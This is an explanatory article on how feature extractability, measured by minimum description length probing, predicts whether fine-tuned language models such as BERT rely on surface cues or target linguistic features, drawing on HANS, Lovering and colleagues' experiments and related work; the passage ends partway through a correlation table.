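# Feature extractability and the generalizations that pretrained language models adopt after fine-tuning

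## Training data that fit two rules

Feature extractability is how easily a classifier can learn a property of a text, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, from a language model's internal activity. Since 2020, researchers have used it to predict which rule a model will adopt when its training examples fit more than one.

The problem comes from how developers train these models. During *pretraining*, a neural network learns from a very large body of text without human labels, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. During *fine-tuning*, developers train the same network further on a smaller set of examples for one task, each with its correct answer. Through pretraining, the network learns to compute a *representation* of each word, which is a list of numbers that varies with the surrounding words. In this line of research, a *feature* is a yes-or-no property of the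 input, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or whether its main verb is in the past tense.

Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so the examples alone cannot determine how a learner will treat new cases. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of a blue triangle called a *blick*. One learner might take the word to mean "triangle" and another "blue object". The factors within a learner that lead it to choose one rule over another are its *inductive bias*.

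When two rules fit a language model's fine-tuning data, one is often better than the other. The better rule uses the *target feature*, which determines the label by definition. The other uses a *surface cue*, a shallow property of the text that happens to correlate with the label in the training data.

### The word-overlap shortcut

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 such sentence pairs. They suspected that a model could do well on MNLI with the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model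 that relies on this shortcut concludes from "the lawyer followed the judge" that "the judge followed the lawyer".

Among the MNLI training pairs with full word overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so it gives the right answer for about 89% of them. The exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they look, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model could fit those pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

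To find out what BERT had learned, McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS, a challenge set, which is a test that includes cases where a suspected shortcut fails. HANS has 30,000 pairs and covers three versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, or copies a complete grammatical unit of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

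BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, it scored between 95% and 99%, depending on the version of the shortcut. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object, such as the lawyer and the judge.

Careful readers could judge the sentences correctly, as three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, but they made errors about as often on pairs where the shortcut works as on pairs where it fails, whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were on pairs where it fails. These scores are from 2019 and don't show how well current systems perform, but they are of interest because of what the same model turned out to contain.

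### What probes found in the same model

One of the other models that McCoy and colleagues tested had no access to word order, which explains its failure on swapped subjects and objects. BERT's failure needs a different explanation. Researchers examine what a network represents by training a *probe*, a classifier that predicts a feature from the network's representations. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed the same version of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned. One of their tasks was semantic role labelling, which for "Mary pushed John" means identifying Mary as the one who pushes and John as the one who gets pushed. A model needs this information to tell the lawyer's role from the judge's.

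The probe was a small network that received only BERT's vectors for the verb and for the phrase in question, so its only information about the rest of the sentence came through those vectors. The experimenters also froze BERT's weights. Tenney, Das and Pavlick, who used the same technique in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), explain that an unfrozen network could rearrange its representations to suit the probe, and the result would then be weak evidence of what BERT had learned in pretraining.

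The probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91.3 overall and 93.6 on the core roles, which include the doer of an action. A comparison probe that used only BERT's context-free word vectors scored 75.4 and 74.9. Lovering and colleagues cite this work for the claim that semantic roles can be recovered from BERT at over 90% accuracy, though the measure is F1 rather than accuracy. The experimenters also marked the relevant phrases in advance, so the probe only had to classify the relation between them. Still, the gain of 16 to 19 points over the context-free vectors is hard to explain unless BERT's representations contain a good deal of information about who did what to whom.

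Lovering and colleagues present this as a general conflict in the research then. Probing studies kept finding rich grammatical structure in pretrained models, yet fine-tuned models often behaved on challenge sets as if they lacked it.

McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had destroyed the information, since MNLI is tiny compared with the text on which BERT was pretrained. That is only a plausibility argument, but their experiment gave stronger evidence. When they added correctly labeled pairs similar to those in HANS to the fine-tuning data, the same pretrained network handled HANS almost perfectly. So BERT could learn the distinction, but the original MNLI data had not led it to do so.

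A probe only has to find the one feature that its labels mark, whereas the labels in fine-tuning may fit two features without favouring the one the task's designers intended. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates learning to extract a linguistic feature from acquiring a bias towards using it. The bias depends on being able to extract the feature, but a model can have that ability and still not favour the feature.

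### Four kinds of example

Natural datasets are poorly suited to studying this choice because they contain many cues at once. Word overlap is complete in only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs, so BERT must have had other ways of labelling the rest. Experimenters therefore construct data with one surface cue and one target feature, each either present or absent, which gives four kinds of example. In the notation of Lovering and colleagues, *s*(*x*) is 1 if sentence *x* has the surface cue and 0 otherwise, *t*(*x*) is defined the same way for the target feature, and the correct label is always *t*(*x*).

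Suppose the task is to accept grammatical sentences and reject ungrammatical ones. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject. The surface cue is that the noun directly before the verb is singular. The sentences below simplify some that Lovering and colleagues used, and asterisks mark the ungrammatical ones.

| Kind | Sentence | *s* | *t* | Correct answer | Answer by the surface cue |
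|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The teachers of the lawyer help the cook. | 1 | 1 | accept | accept |
| Neither | *The teachers of the lawyers helps the cook. | 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| Cue only | *The teachers of the lawyer helps the cook. | 1 | 0 | reject | accept |
| Target only | The teachers of the lawyers help the cook. | 0 | 1 | accept | reject |

An experimenter fine-tunes the model on the first two kinds alone. These are *ambiguous data* because a model that checks agreement and a model that checks whether "lawyer" is singular will both label every training sentence correctly. The other two kinds make up the *disambiguating test*. The agreement rule labels all of these sentences correctly and the surface rule labels them all incorrectly, so the model's answers show which rule it follows.

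However, a model could also learn from the first two rows to accept any sentence with "help" and reject any with "helps". That rule fits the training data and passes the disambiguating test without any reference to the subject. Mixing in singular subjects ("The teacher of the lawyer helps the cook") fixes this, because the form of the verb then no longer predicts the label. Lovering and colleagues' templates do allow singular subjects, but no experimenter can block every alternative of this sort. Warstadt and Bowman, in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020), call this a fundamental limitation of the design. The design can show that a model's answers match a structural rule and contradict a particular rival, but it cannot prove that the model has adopted that structural rule.

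The conclusions a test supports also depend on which of the two disambiguating kinds of example it contains. A model might accept a sentence only when the cue and the target feature are both present. It would correctly reject cue-only sentences, so only target-only sentences would show that it depends on the cue. In their experiments with English sentences, Lovering and colleagues tested on cue-only examples but not target-only ones, which are often hard to generate. A low error rate on those tests rules out reliance on the cue alone, but not a rule that requires both features. Warstadt and colleagues included both kinds of example.

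Before testing which feature a model relied on, they checked that it could learn each one separately from unambiguous data, because a model that cannot detect agreement can only rely on the other feature. They also generated the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so that a model could not succeed by recognising sentence patterns from training.

### The poverty of the stimulus

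Linguists had been arguing for decades about learners whose data fit two rules. The classic case is the English yes-or-no question. A child who hears "The zebra does chuckle" and "Does the zebra chuckle?" could infer that one forms a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The first rule is linear, since it depends on word order, and the second is structural, since it depends on the sentence's hierarchy. They give the same result for most short sentences but different results when the subject contains its own clause, as in this example from McCoy, Frank and Linzen: "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle." The structural rule yields "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the linear rule yields "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

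Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that would distinguish the two rules, yet all children learn the structural one. He concluded that humans have an innate bias towards rules based on hierarchy, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. Some linguists have disputed the empirical claims, and a larger literature covers the debate over what kind of mechanism would explain the preference.

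Colin Wilson turned the argument into an experimental procedure in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias* (2006). He taught people a language game in which a "k" sound changes to "ch" before certain vowels. Some participants heard the change only before the vowel of *cape* and were then tested on new words containing the vowel of *keep*. Others learned it before the vowel of *keep* and were tested on the vowel of *cape*. People extended the change from *cape* to *keep* but not from *keep* to *cape*. Both groups had equally limited evidence, so Wilson attributed the asymmetry to a bias in learners towards changes between perceptually similar sounds ("k" is more easily confused with "ch" before the vowel of *keep*).

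Warstadt and colleagues credit Wilson's study for the design of their own. They use a pretrained network in place of the participant and a fine-tuning set in place of the limited evidence. Chomsky's conclusion concerned what a learner has before any experience of language, but a pretrained network has already processed a great deal of text and may have learned its bias from it.

### Why held-out accuracy does not separate the rules

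Researchers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on data held out from training. If the data contain only the "both" and "neither" kinds, then *s*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for every held-out example, so the two rules give identical answers. Held-out accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two rules, even with more data of the same kinds.

Real datasets usually contain some *counterexamples*, on which the surface cue predicts the wrong label. If they make up a share *p* of the data, a model that follows the cue still scores 1 − *p*, so a few of them barely lower its score. MNLI's 261 contradicting pairs are about 11% of the pairs with full overlap and less than 0.07% of the training set. If the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, a model could get every such case wrong, label everything else correctly, and score above 99.9%. For the same reason, training does little to discourage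 the shortcut. When added training pairs nearly eliminated BERT's errors on HANS, its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen showed the gap between the two measures in a more controlled experiment. They trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, using only sentences that fit both the linear and the structural rule. They compared three types of recurrent network, which read a sentence one word at a time, and trained 100 copies of each with the same data and attention mechanism. On held-out sentences that fit both rules, median accuracy was 1.00 for all three types. On sentences that separate the rules, the median share of questions that began with the auxiliary required by the structural rule was 0.64 for the first type, 0.17 for the second and 0.01 for the third.

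Results varied even among networks of the same type. Copies of the first type, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, scored anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90. None of these networks had been pretrained. In a pretrained model, the choice between the two rules may also depend on how easily each of the two features can be extracted from the model's representations at the start of fine-tuning.

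## Extractability and how it is measured

Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy after training on all the available data. That score shows whether the probe learned the feature, but not how much data it needed. One probe might reach 99% after fifty examples and another only after fifty thousand, yet their final scores would be the same. When two rules both fit the fine-tuning data, the difference in how many examples their features require could determine which rule a model learns first.

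Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that final accuracy can be misleading. They trained probes on the language model ELMo for two tasks. One was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The other was Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word has a randomly chosen tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Yet on ELMo's lowest layer, which has one fixed vector per word, the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones.

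Accuracy also changed with details that shouldn't matter. With one random seed, ELMo's first contextual layer scored 97.48% on real tags and the second scored 97.31%. With another seed, the second layer scored higher, at 97.48% to the first layer's 97.38%. Voita and Titov also tried ten versions of the probe on the lowest layer, and accuracy ranked the real and random tasks incorrectly in eight of them.

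### From a probe to a code length

They instead measure how well a probe compresses the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of *n* sentences, but only Alice has the labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are *K* possible labels and she cannot predict them, each label takes log₂ *K* bits, or one bit for a yes-or-no feature. This scheme is called the uniform code.

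If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, she can send the labels in fewer bits. Information theory guarantees a code that takes −log₂ *p* bits to send a label, where *p* is the probability the probe gave to that label. A true label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 bits if it gave 0.99, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01. The average number of bits per label is the cross-entropy loss that training already minimises, so a probe that predicts the labels better also compresses them better.

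Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, and sending him its weights would cost bits too. The *prequential* code (also called the online code) gets round this by having him train the same probe himself. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, had already applied it to neural networks. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

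1. Alice sends the first *n*₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those *n*₁ examples. Their probes are identical because everything that went into them is.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block of labels, and Bob uses his copy to decode them.
4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, Alice encodes the next block with it, and they repeat this until Bob has every label.

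If the blocks end at examples *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on up to *n*, and *p*ⱼ is the probe trained on the first *n*ⱼ examples, the total number of bits is

MDL = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ *p*ⱼ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

The outer sum runs over the probes, and the inner sum runs over the examples that each probe encodes, from *n*ⱼ + 1 to *n*ⱼ₊₁. Researchers report this total as the minimum description length (MDL), although it is only the length of one good code and a shorter code might exist. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount of data sent at each step.

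Each probe encodes labels it has not yet trained on. If the probe can learn a feature from a few examples, the feature's labels therefore start to take few bits to encode early in the transmission, while the labels for a harder feature still take many bits for many blocks.

### A worked example

An invented dataset has 1,600 sentences and two yes-or-no features. Feature A is whether the sentence contains "the", and feature B is whether the verb agrees with its subject. After training on 800 sentences, the probe for each feature labels 99% of the remaining 800 correctly. If a probe always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, encoding those 800 labels takes about 0.08 bits per label.

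| Block | Labels sent | Labels already sent | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.08 | 16 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0.08 | 32 | 0.30 | 120 |
| 5 | 800 | 800 | 0.08 | 64 | 0.08 | 64 |
| Total | 1,600 | | | 222 | | 519 |

The two probes end with the same accuracy and loss, but feature B requires more than twice as many bits. The whole difference comes from blocks 2 to 4, when the probe for B was still learning.

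MDL separated Voita and Titov's two tagging tasks in the same way. On ELMo's lowest layer, where accuracy had favoured the random tags, the real tags took 173 kilobits to encode and the random ones 302. On the next layer up, the figures were 96 and 515. MDL ranked the two tasks correctly with all ten versions of the probe, and it ranked ELMo's layers consistently across five random seeds.

As a check, Voita and Titov also used a second code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights and training prunes the units the probe doesn't need. The totals for the lowest layer were similar to those from the first code, at 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. The pruned probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags. So the real tags, which needed less data, also needed a smaller probe. Voita and Titov take both results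 to reflect how regular the relation between the representations and the labels is.

### How the total depends on the amount of data

An MDL score includes both the extra bits needed while the probe is learning and the loss that remains afterward. If Bob had the final probe from the start, the 1,600 labels in the example would take 0.08 bits each, or 128 bits in all, for either feature. Subtracting this from each score leaves 94 bits for feature A and 391 for feature B. Blier and Ollivier interpret this remainder as the amount of information about the data that the trained parameters contain. Their interpretation was heuristic, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of it, showing that a closely related quantity called prequential regret is an upper bound on the description length of a network's trained parameters.

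Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out a weakness in MDL, its dependence on the number of training examples the experimenter uses. MDL is the area under the curve of loss against number of training examples, so if some loss remains after learning, the area grows without limit as examples are added. In the example, another 1,600 sentences at 0.08 bits per label would add 128 bits to each feature's MDL. The ratio of A to B would rise from 0.43 to 0.54, although neither feature had become easier or harder to learn.

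More data can even reverse the ranking of two representations by MDL. Whitney and colleagues compare a representation that supplies the right label with occasional errors to one from which a learner can work out the label perfectly, given enough examples. The first has the shorter code on a small dataset, but the second does on a large one. They propose instead fixing a target loss and counting only the loss above it. The problem is milder when a feature determines the label exactly, as in the experiments on surface cues and target features, because once a classifier has fully learned such a feature, further examples add almost nothing to the code length. Even so, MDL scores are comparable only when they are computed on the same number of examples.

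### The two measurements for a surface cue and a target feature

Lovering and colleagues adapted this method to predict which rule a fine-tuned model adopts. They define *relative extractability* as MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), where *s* is the surface cue and *t* the target feature. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract than the cue. If feature A in the worked example were the cue and feature B the target, the ratio would be 222/519, or about 0.43, so the cue would be easier to extract.

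Each of the two measurements requires data in which one feature varies and the other stays constant. Otherwise, the classifier could use either feature. The four kinds of example provide such data.

| Measurement | Sentences labelled "yes" | Sentences labelled "no" | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDL(*s*) | cue only | neither | target absent |
| MDL(*t*), direct | target only | neither | cue absent |
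| MDL(*t*), indirect | both | cue only | cue present |

Measuring MDL(*t*) directly mirrors the measurement of MDL(*s*), but it requires target-only sentences. Lovering and colleagues lacked these for English, so they used the indirect measurement. For example, one of their target features is whether a word such as "ever" appears in a context that permits it, and the matching cue is the presence of "no" or "not". A target-only sentence would have to permit "ever" without using either word.

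BERT reached more than 99% accuracy on the target feature in all 20 English datasets when it had only that feature to learn. But its MDL(*t*) ranged from 93 bits in the easiest dataset to 443 in the hardest.

Lovering and colleagues compared the indirect measurement with the direct one on synthetic data, where they could generate all four kinds of example, to see whether it was a fair substitute. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, the surface cue was the presence of the number 2, and the classifier was a small recurrent network with no pretraining. They tried four target features.

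| Target feature | Indirect MDL(*t*), kilobits | Direct MDL(*t*), kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 193.92 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.19 | 248.68 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 607.46 |

The two methods rank the features in the same order. They give similar values for the first three, but the direct measurement is about 53% higher for the last one. Indirect scores therefore seem reliable for ranking features that differ greatly in difficulty, but less reliable for close comparisons. The check used only four features and an untrained network, so it doesn't establish how well the two methods agree for BERT and English sentences.

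### Scores above the uniform code

Several of these values are larger than they should be. The datasets contained 200,000 examples, so Alice could send all the labels in 200 kilobits with the uniform code, but the feature that compares the first and last numbers took 398 or 607 kilobits. If she could fall back on the uniform code for any block where the classifier did worse, she would never have to send much more than 200 kilobits.

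Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting on the small early blocks. Their first block was 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences of numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. A network can fit a set this small by memorising accidental patterns, and it then makes confident mistakes on the next block. Encoding a true label takes about ten bits if the classifier gave it a probability of one in a thousand, compared with one bit under the uniform code.

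For such features, MDL reflects both how many examples a network needs and how overconfident it is before it has them. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) notes that prequential codes in general rely on a suitable method for estimating the parameters from the data so far. A training procedure that produced less confident predictions from small samples could give a shorter code for the same feature. The overfitting probably had little effect on the ranking in the synthetic experiments, where the easiest target took less than a kilobit to encode and the others took hundreds. But it makes the exact size of a ratio hard to interpret.

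Lovering and colleagues also measured extractability by the area under the validation loss curve, which tracks a network's loss on held-out examples during training. This measure is similar to MDL, since the area is small when a network learns a feature quickly. The two measures sometimes disagreed, but their overall trends were similar for all four pretrained transformers tested. This was not the case for a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors.

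### Frozen and unfrozen classifiers

Voita and Titov's probe receives vectors from a frozen model, as Tenney and colleagues' probe of BERT did. Lovering and colleagues instead train the entire network to detect the feature. One can object that a low MDL then shows only that the feature is easy to learn from the pretrained starting point, not that the pretrained representations encode it.

The objection is right about what MDL measures. This is clearest in the synthetic experiments, where the network had no pretraining and so no learned representations to extract features from. Its MDL could only measure how quickly a new network learns each feature. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) builds this interpretation into its definition of MDL for fine-tuning, which depends on the dataset, the initial weights and the training algorithm.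 A different learning rate could therefore change the MDL without any change to the pretrained model.

They also warn that MDL does not cleanly separate a capability that was latent in the model from one that fine-tuning had to teach. When MDL(*t*) is high, the model may represent the target feature in a form that is hard to extract, or it may not represent the feature at all.

However, ease of learning may be more relevant for predicting the result of fine-tuning, since fine-tuning usually changes all the weights too. A probe on frozen representations can underestimate the extractability of a feature that the full network would learn quickly. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used a linear probe to detect full word overlap, the cue behind BERT's errors on HANS, from a single frozen vector that BERT produces for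 a pair of sentences.

Mendelson and Belinkov report *compression*, the uniform code length divided by the MDL, so higher values mean that the feature is easier to extract. For word overlap, compression was 1.4 for a network with random weights, 1.9 for pretrained BERT and 3.2 for BERT after ordinary fine-tuning on natural language inference. Fine-tuned BERT relied heavily on word overlap, although the probe's accuracy on pretrained BERT was only 77%, which alone would suggest that BERT could barely detect the feature. The probe had only one vector, which pretraining had not optimized for this purpose, whereas the full network can compare the words of the two sentences directly.

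Results from probing classifiers that update the pretrained model do not automatically carry over to those that freeze it. Lovering and colleagues conclude that probing classifiers can be viewed as measures of a pretrained representation's inductive biases, and their experiments support this for unfrozen classifiers. Most probing studies freeze the model, and the experiments do not establish whether scores from those studies predict fine-tuning equally well.

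### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

Immer and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations*, argue that probing should always have been about inductive bias. The older aim was to measure how much information about a feature a representation contains. Whitney and colleagues explain that this aim leads to odd results because processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, so the raw text is always at least as good by this standard as the best representation of it. An encrypted message likewise contains all the information in the original, even if it is very hard to read.

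Immer and colleagues instead score each pairing of a representation with a probe by its *Bayesian evidence*. This is the probability that the pairing assigns to all the labels before any training, averaged over the possible settings of the probe's weights. A pairing scores well if a large share of those settings already fit the labels, and in that sense it has the right bias for the task.

The connection to MDL follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of all the labels is the product of each label's probability given the labels before it. Taking −log₂ turns this product into a sum of bits, which is the length of a prequential code with one label per block and a Bayesian average in place of a trained probe. For this kind of learner, high evidence is therefore equivalent to a short code length.

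Immer and colleagues found that on some tasks fastText, a set of word vectors that do not vary with context, offered a better inductive bias than BERT. This makes sense if the score measures how directly a particular learner can get from the representation to the answer, rather than how much information about language BERT encodes. *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2021) also found description length to be a sensitive measure of inductive bias in sequence-to-sequence networks.

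This work supports Lovering and colleagues' general idea that a code length can measure a bias, but their procedure also lets the representation change during the measurement. It assigns a separate bias to each of the two features and compares these biases, whereas Bayesian evidence compares representations on a single task.

### Does the measurement repeat the experiment?

The indirect version of MDL(*t*) raises a further difficulty. When Lovering and colleagues add counterexamples to the fine-tuning data, the network must learn to accept "both" sentences and reject "cue only" ones. MDL(*t*) measures how hard it is to learn that same distinction, with the same pretrained network, kinds of sentence and labels. The main difference is that the fine-tuning data also contain "neither" sentences. A sceptic could say that the measurement is a smaller version of the outcome it is supposed to predict,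 and that a correlation between them shows only that networks need more examples of a distinction they are slow to learn.

This problem is less serious because relative extractability predicted how many counterexamples a model needed better than MDL(*t*) alone did. That ratio also depends on MDL(*s*), which comes from a task that conflicts with the fine-tuning task. For MDL(*s*), the classifier learns to give "cue only" and "neither" sentences different labels, whereas in fine-tuning both are labeled "reject". The objection is also weak for ambiguous data, because the network sees no "cue only" sentences during fine-tuning, so its choice of rule cannot come from practice at rejecting them.

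There is also a theoretical reason to expect the comparison between features to matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of its training data. The total is a fixed cost for describing the rule plus a cost for every example that the rule predicts badly. Applied to a surface cue and a target feature, with fixed costs *L*ₛ and *L*ₜ, suppose that relying on the cue costs an extra *d* bits per example because of the counterexamples. With *N* training examples, the target rule gives the shorter description once

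*N* × *d* > *L*ₜ − *L*ₛ

If the data are fully ambiguous, *d* is zero, and the model predicts that the network will adopt the rule with the shorter description however many examples there are. Adding counterexamples raises *d*, so the network should switch to the target rule with less data. The model combines the two factors in Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, extractability and evidence against the cue, but it uses the difference between the description lengths rather than their ratio.

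Marty and colleagues tested the model on images of handwritten digits, in which colours and small watermarks also helped to predict the label. They measured each feature's description length on separate data with all the other features shuffled, then used these lengths to predict the dataset size at which a network would switch from one feature to another. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the model predicts a sharp change.

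These measurements also involved learning, but on data in which only one feature predicted the label, so the result is harder to dismiss as circular. The networks began with random weights and classified images, so the result may not apply to pretrained language models. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to describe before fine-tuning begins, but they did not test this.

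The resemblance between measurement and outcome limits the practical use of relative extractability. To compute MDL(*t*) indirectly, a developer needs labelled sentences that contain the cue without the target. The same sentences would teach a model to stop relying on the cue, so a developer who has enough of them could add them to the fine-tuning data instead.

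## Relative extractability and the rule a model adopts

According to Lovering and colleagues, two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned model will use the target feature. One is relative extractability, MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*). The other is the *counterexample rate*, the share of training examples that are counterexamples. In their experiments, every counterexample has the cue but lacks the target feature. They expected a model to need fewer counterexamples when the target feature is easier to extract relative to the cue.

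A model's ability to learn the target feature does not explain when it uses that feature. The pretrained models could learn both features of nearly every pair when they had to learn only one at a time, yet they adopted the target feature readily on some datasets and only after many counterexamples on others. In the final version of the paper, Lovering and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not predict this difference.

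### Sequences of numbers

The first experiments reused the number sequences, the cue (the presence of the number 2), the four targets and the untrained LSTM from the comparison of direct and indirect measurements. Number sequences let the experimenters control exactly which features each example had.

The initial training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of these with counterexamples and trained a network on each version, as well as on the original set. They then tested each network on 1,000 new sequences of each of the four kinds.

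The easiest target was "the sequence contains a 1". Its relative extractability was slightly above 1 (1.259 in the paper's table, 1.295 in its figure). With 0.1% counterexamples, or 200 sequences, the network made no errors on any of the four kinds of test sequence. It makes sense that at least a few counterexamples were needed, because containing a 1 and containing a 2 are features of the same type, and fully ambiguous data do little to favor one over the other.

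The other three targets had a relative extractability of 0.002 or less. With these, the network kept making errors until counterexamples were a large part of the training set, and it failed even then when the target was that the first and last numbers match.

Unlike the later experiments with English sentences, this one used the same cue throughout, so differences in how easily the network learned the cue cannot explain the results. However, one of the four targets was easy and the other three were very hard, with no extractability ratios between 0.002 and 1.26. The experiment therefore shows that a large difference in extractability matters, but not how the necessary counterexample rate changes as the ratio rises.

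### Twenty pairs of English features

For the main experiments, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to label sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. They chose this task partly because linguistic theory specifies what makes such sentences grammatical, and so clearly defines the target feature. They wrote templates for three grammatical phenomena.

| Target feature | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Datasets |
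|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The girls are playing. | *The girls is playing. | 7 |
| A word such as "ever" appears only where the context permits it | No girl ever played. | *A girl ever played. | 4 |
| A missing object goes with a word such as "what" | I know what you recognized. | *I know that you recognized. | 9 |

Linguists call words such as "ever" and "any" *negative polarity items* because they usually need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. The third phenomenon is a *filler-gap dependency*. The verb "recognized" normally takes an object, and the object's position can be empty (the gap) only if a word such as "what" (the filler) stands for the object elsewhere in the sentence.

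The experimenters paired each target with a cue that accompanied the "acceptable" label in training. Some cues were particular words, such as "often" at the start of the sentence. Others were sentence length, verb tense, or whether certain nouns were singular. Agreement also had a *recent-noun* cue, which holds if the verb agrees with the noun directly before it. The agreement and filler-gap templates came in simpler and harder versions, which brought the total to 20 datasets. One filler-gap dataset had no added cue.

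Lovering and colleagues tested the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but had more pretraining, GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, and T5 learned to produce one text from another. For comparison, they also trained an LSTM with GloVe vectors as input, which are pretrained but give each word the same vector in every context. Simpler networks, including one that ignores word order, could not solve the tasks in pilot studies.

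Each fine-tuning set started with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The counterexample rates were the same as before. Each model had 420 fine-tuning runs, one for each combination of 20 pairs, 7 rates and 3 random seeds.

### One pair from start to finish

One of the pairs combines negative polarity items with the cue that the sentence contains "no" or "not".

| Kind | Sentence | Correct answer |
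|---|---|---|
| Both | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | accept |
| Neither | *The student who was wrong ever resigned. | reject |
| Cue only | *The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | reject |

The third sentence contains a negation, but it is inside the clause about the student, so it cannot permit "ever" in the main clause. To get this right, a model has to take the sentence's structure into account.

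The experimenters first found that BERT needed 46 bits to encode the cue and 225 to encode the target feature, so relative extractability was about 0.20. The hypothesis therefore predicts that BERT will initially rely on the negation word and need a fairly high rate of counterexamples to stop.

They then fine-tuned BERT on each of the seven versions of the training set. At a rate of 0%, the training set contained only the first two kinds of sentence. It contained about two counterexamples at 0.1% and about twenty at 1%, and at 50%, half of it consisted of sentences of the third kind. After each run, they tested the model on 1,000 new sentences of each kind.

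Lovering and colleagues summarise the seven results in one number, the *adoption threshold*, which they write as *s*-rate*. It is the lowest counterexample rate they tested at which the fine-tuned model's F-score on the test set is above 0.99. If a model scored 0.70 at 0%, 0.85 at 0.1%, 0.98 at 1% and 0.995 at 5%, its threshold would be 5%.

F-score combines precision, the share of accepted sentences that are acceptable, with recall, the share of acceptable sentences that the model accepts. A model that follows the cue perfectly accepts 1,000 acceptable sentences and 1,000 unacceptable ones. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F-score is 0.67. To score above 0.99 with perfect recall, it can wrongly accept at most 20 of the 2,000 unacceptable sentences. This threshold is strict enough to exclude a model that rarely follows the cue but still accepts 3% of the cue-only sentences.

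### How well the ratio predicted the threshold

Lovering and colleagues then asked whether pairs with higher relative extractability had lower thresholds. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs on the two measures. A value of −1 would mean that one order was the exact reverse of the other, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Model | Earlier version of the paper | Final version |
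|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | −0.58 | −0.48 |

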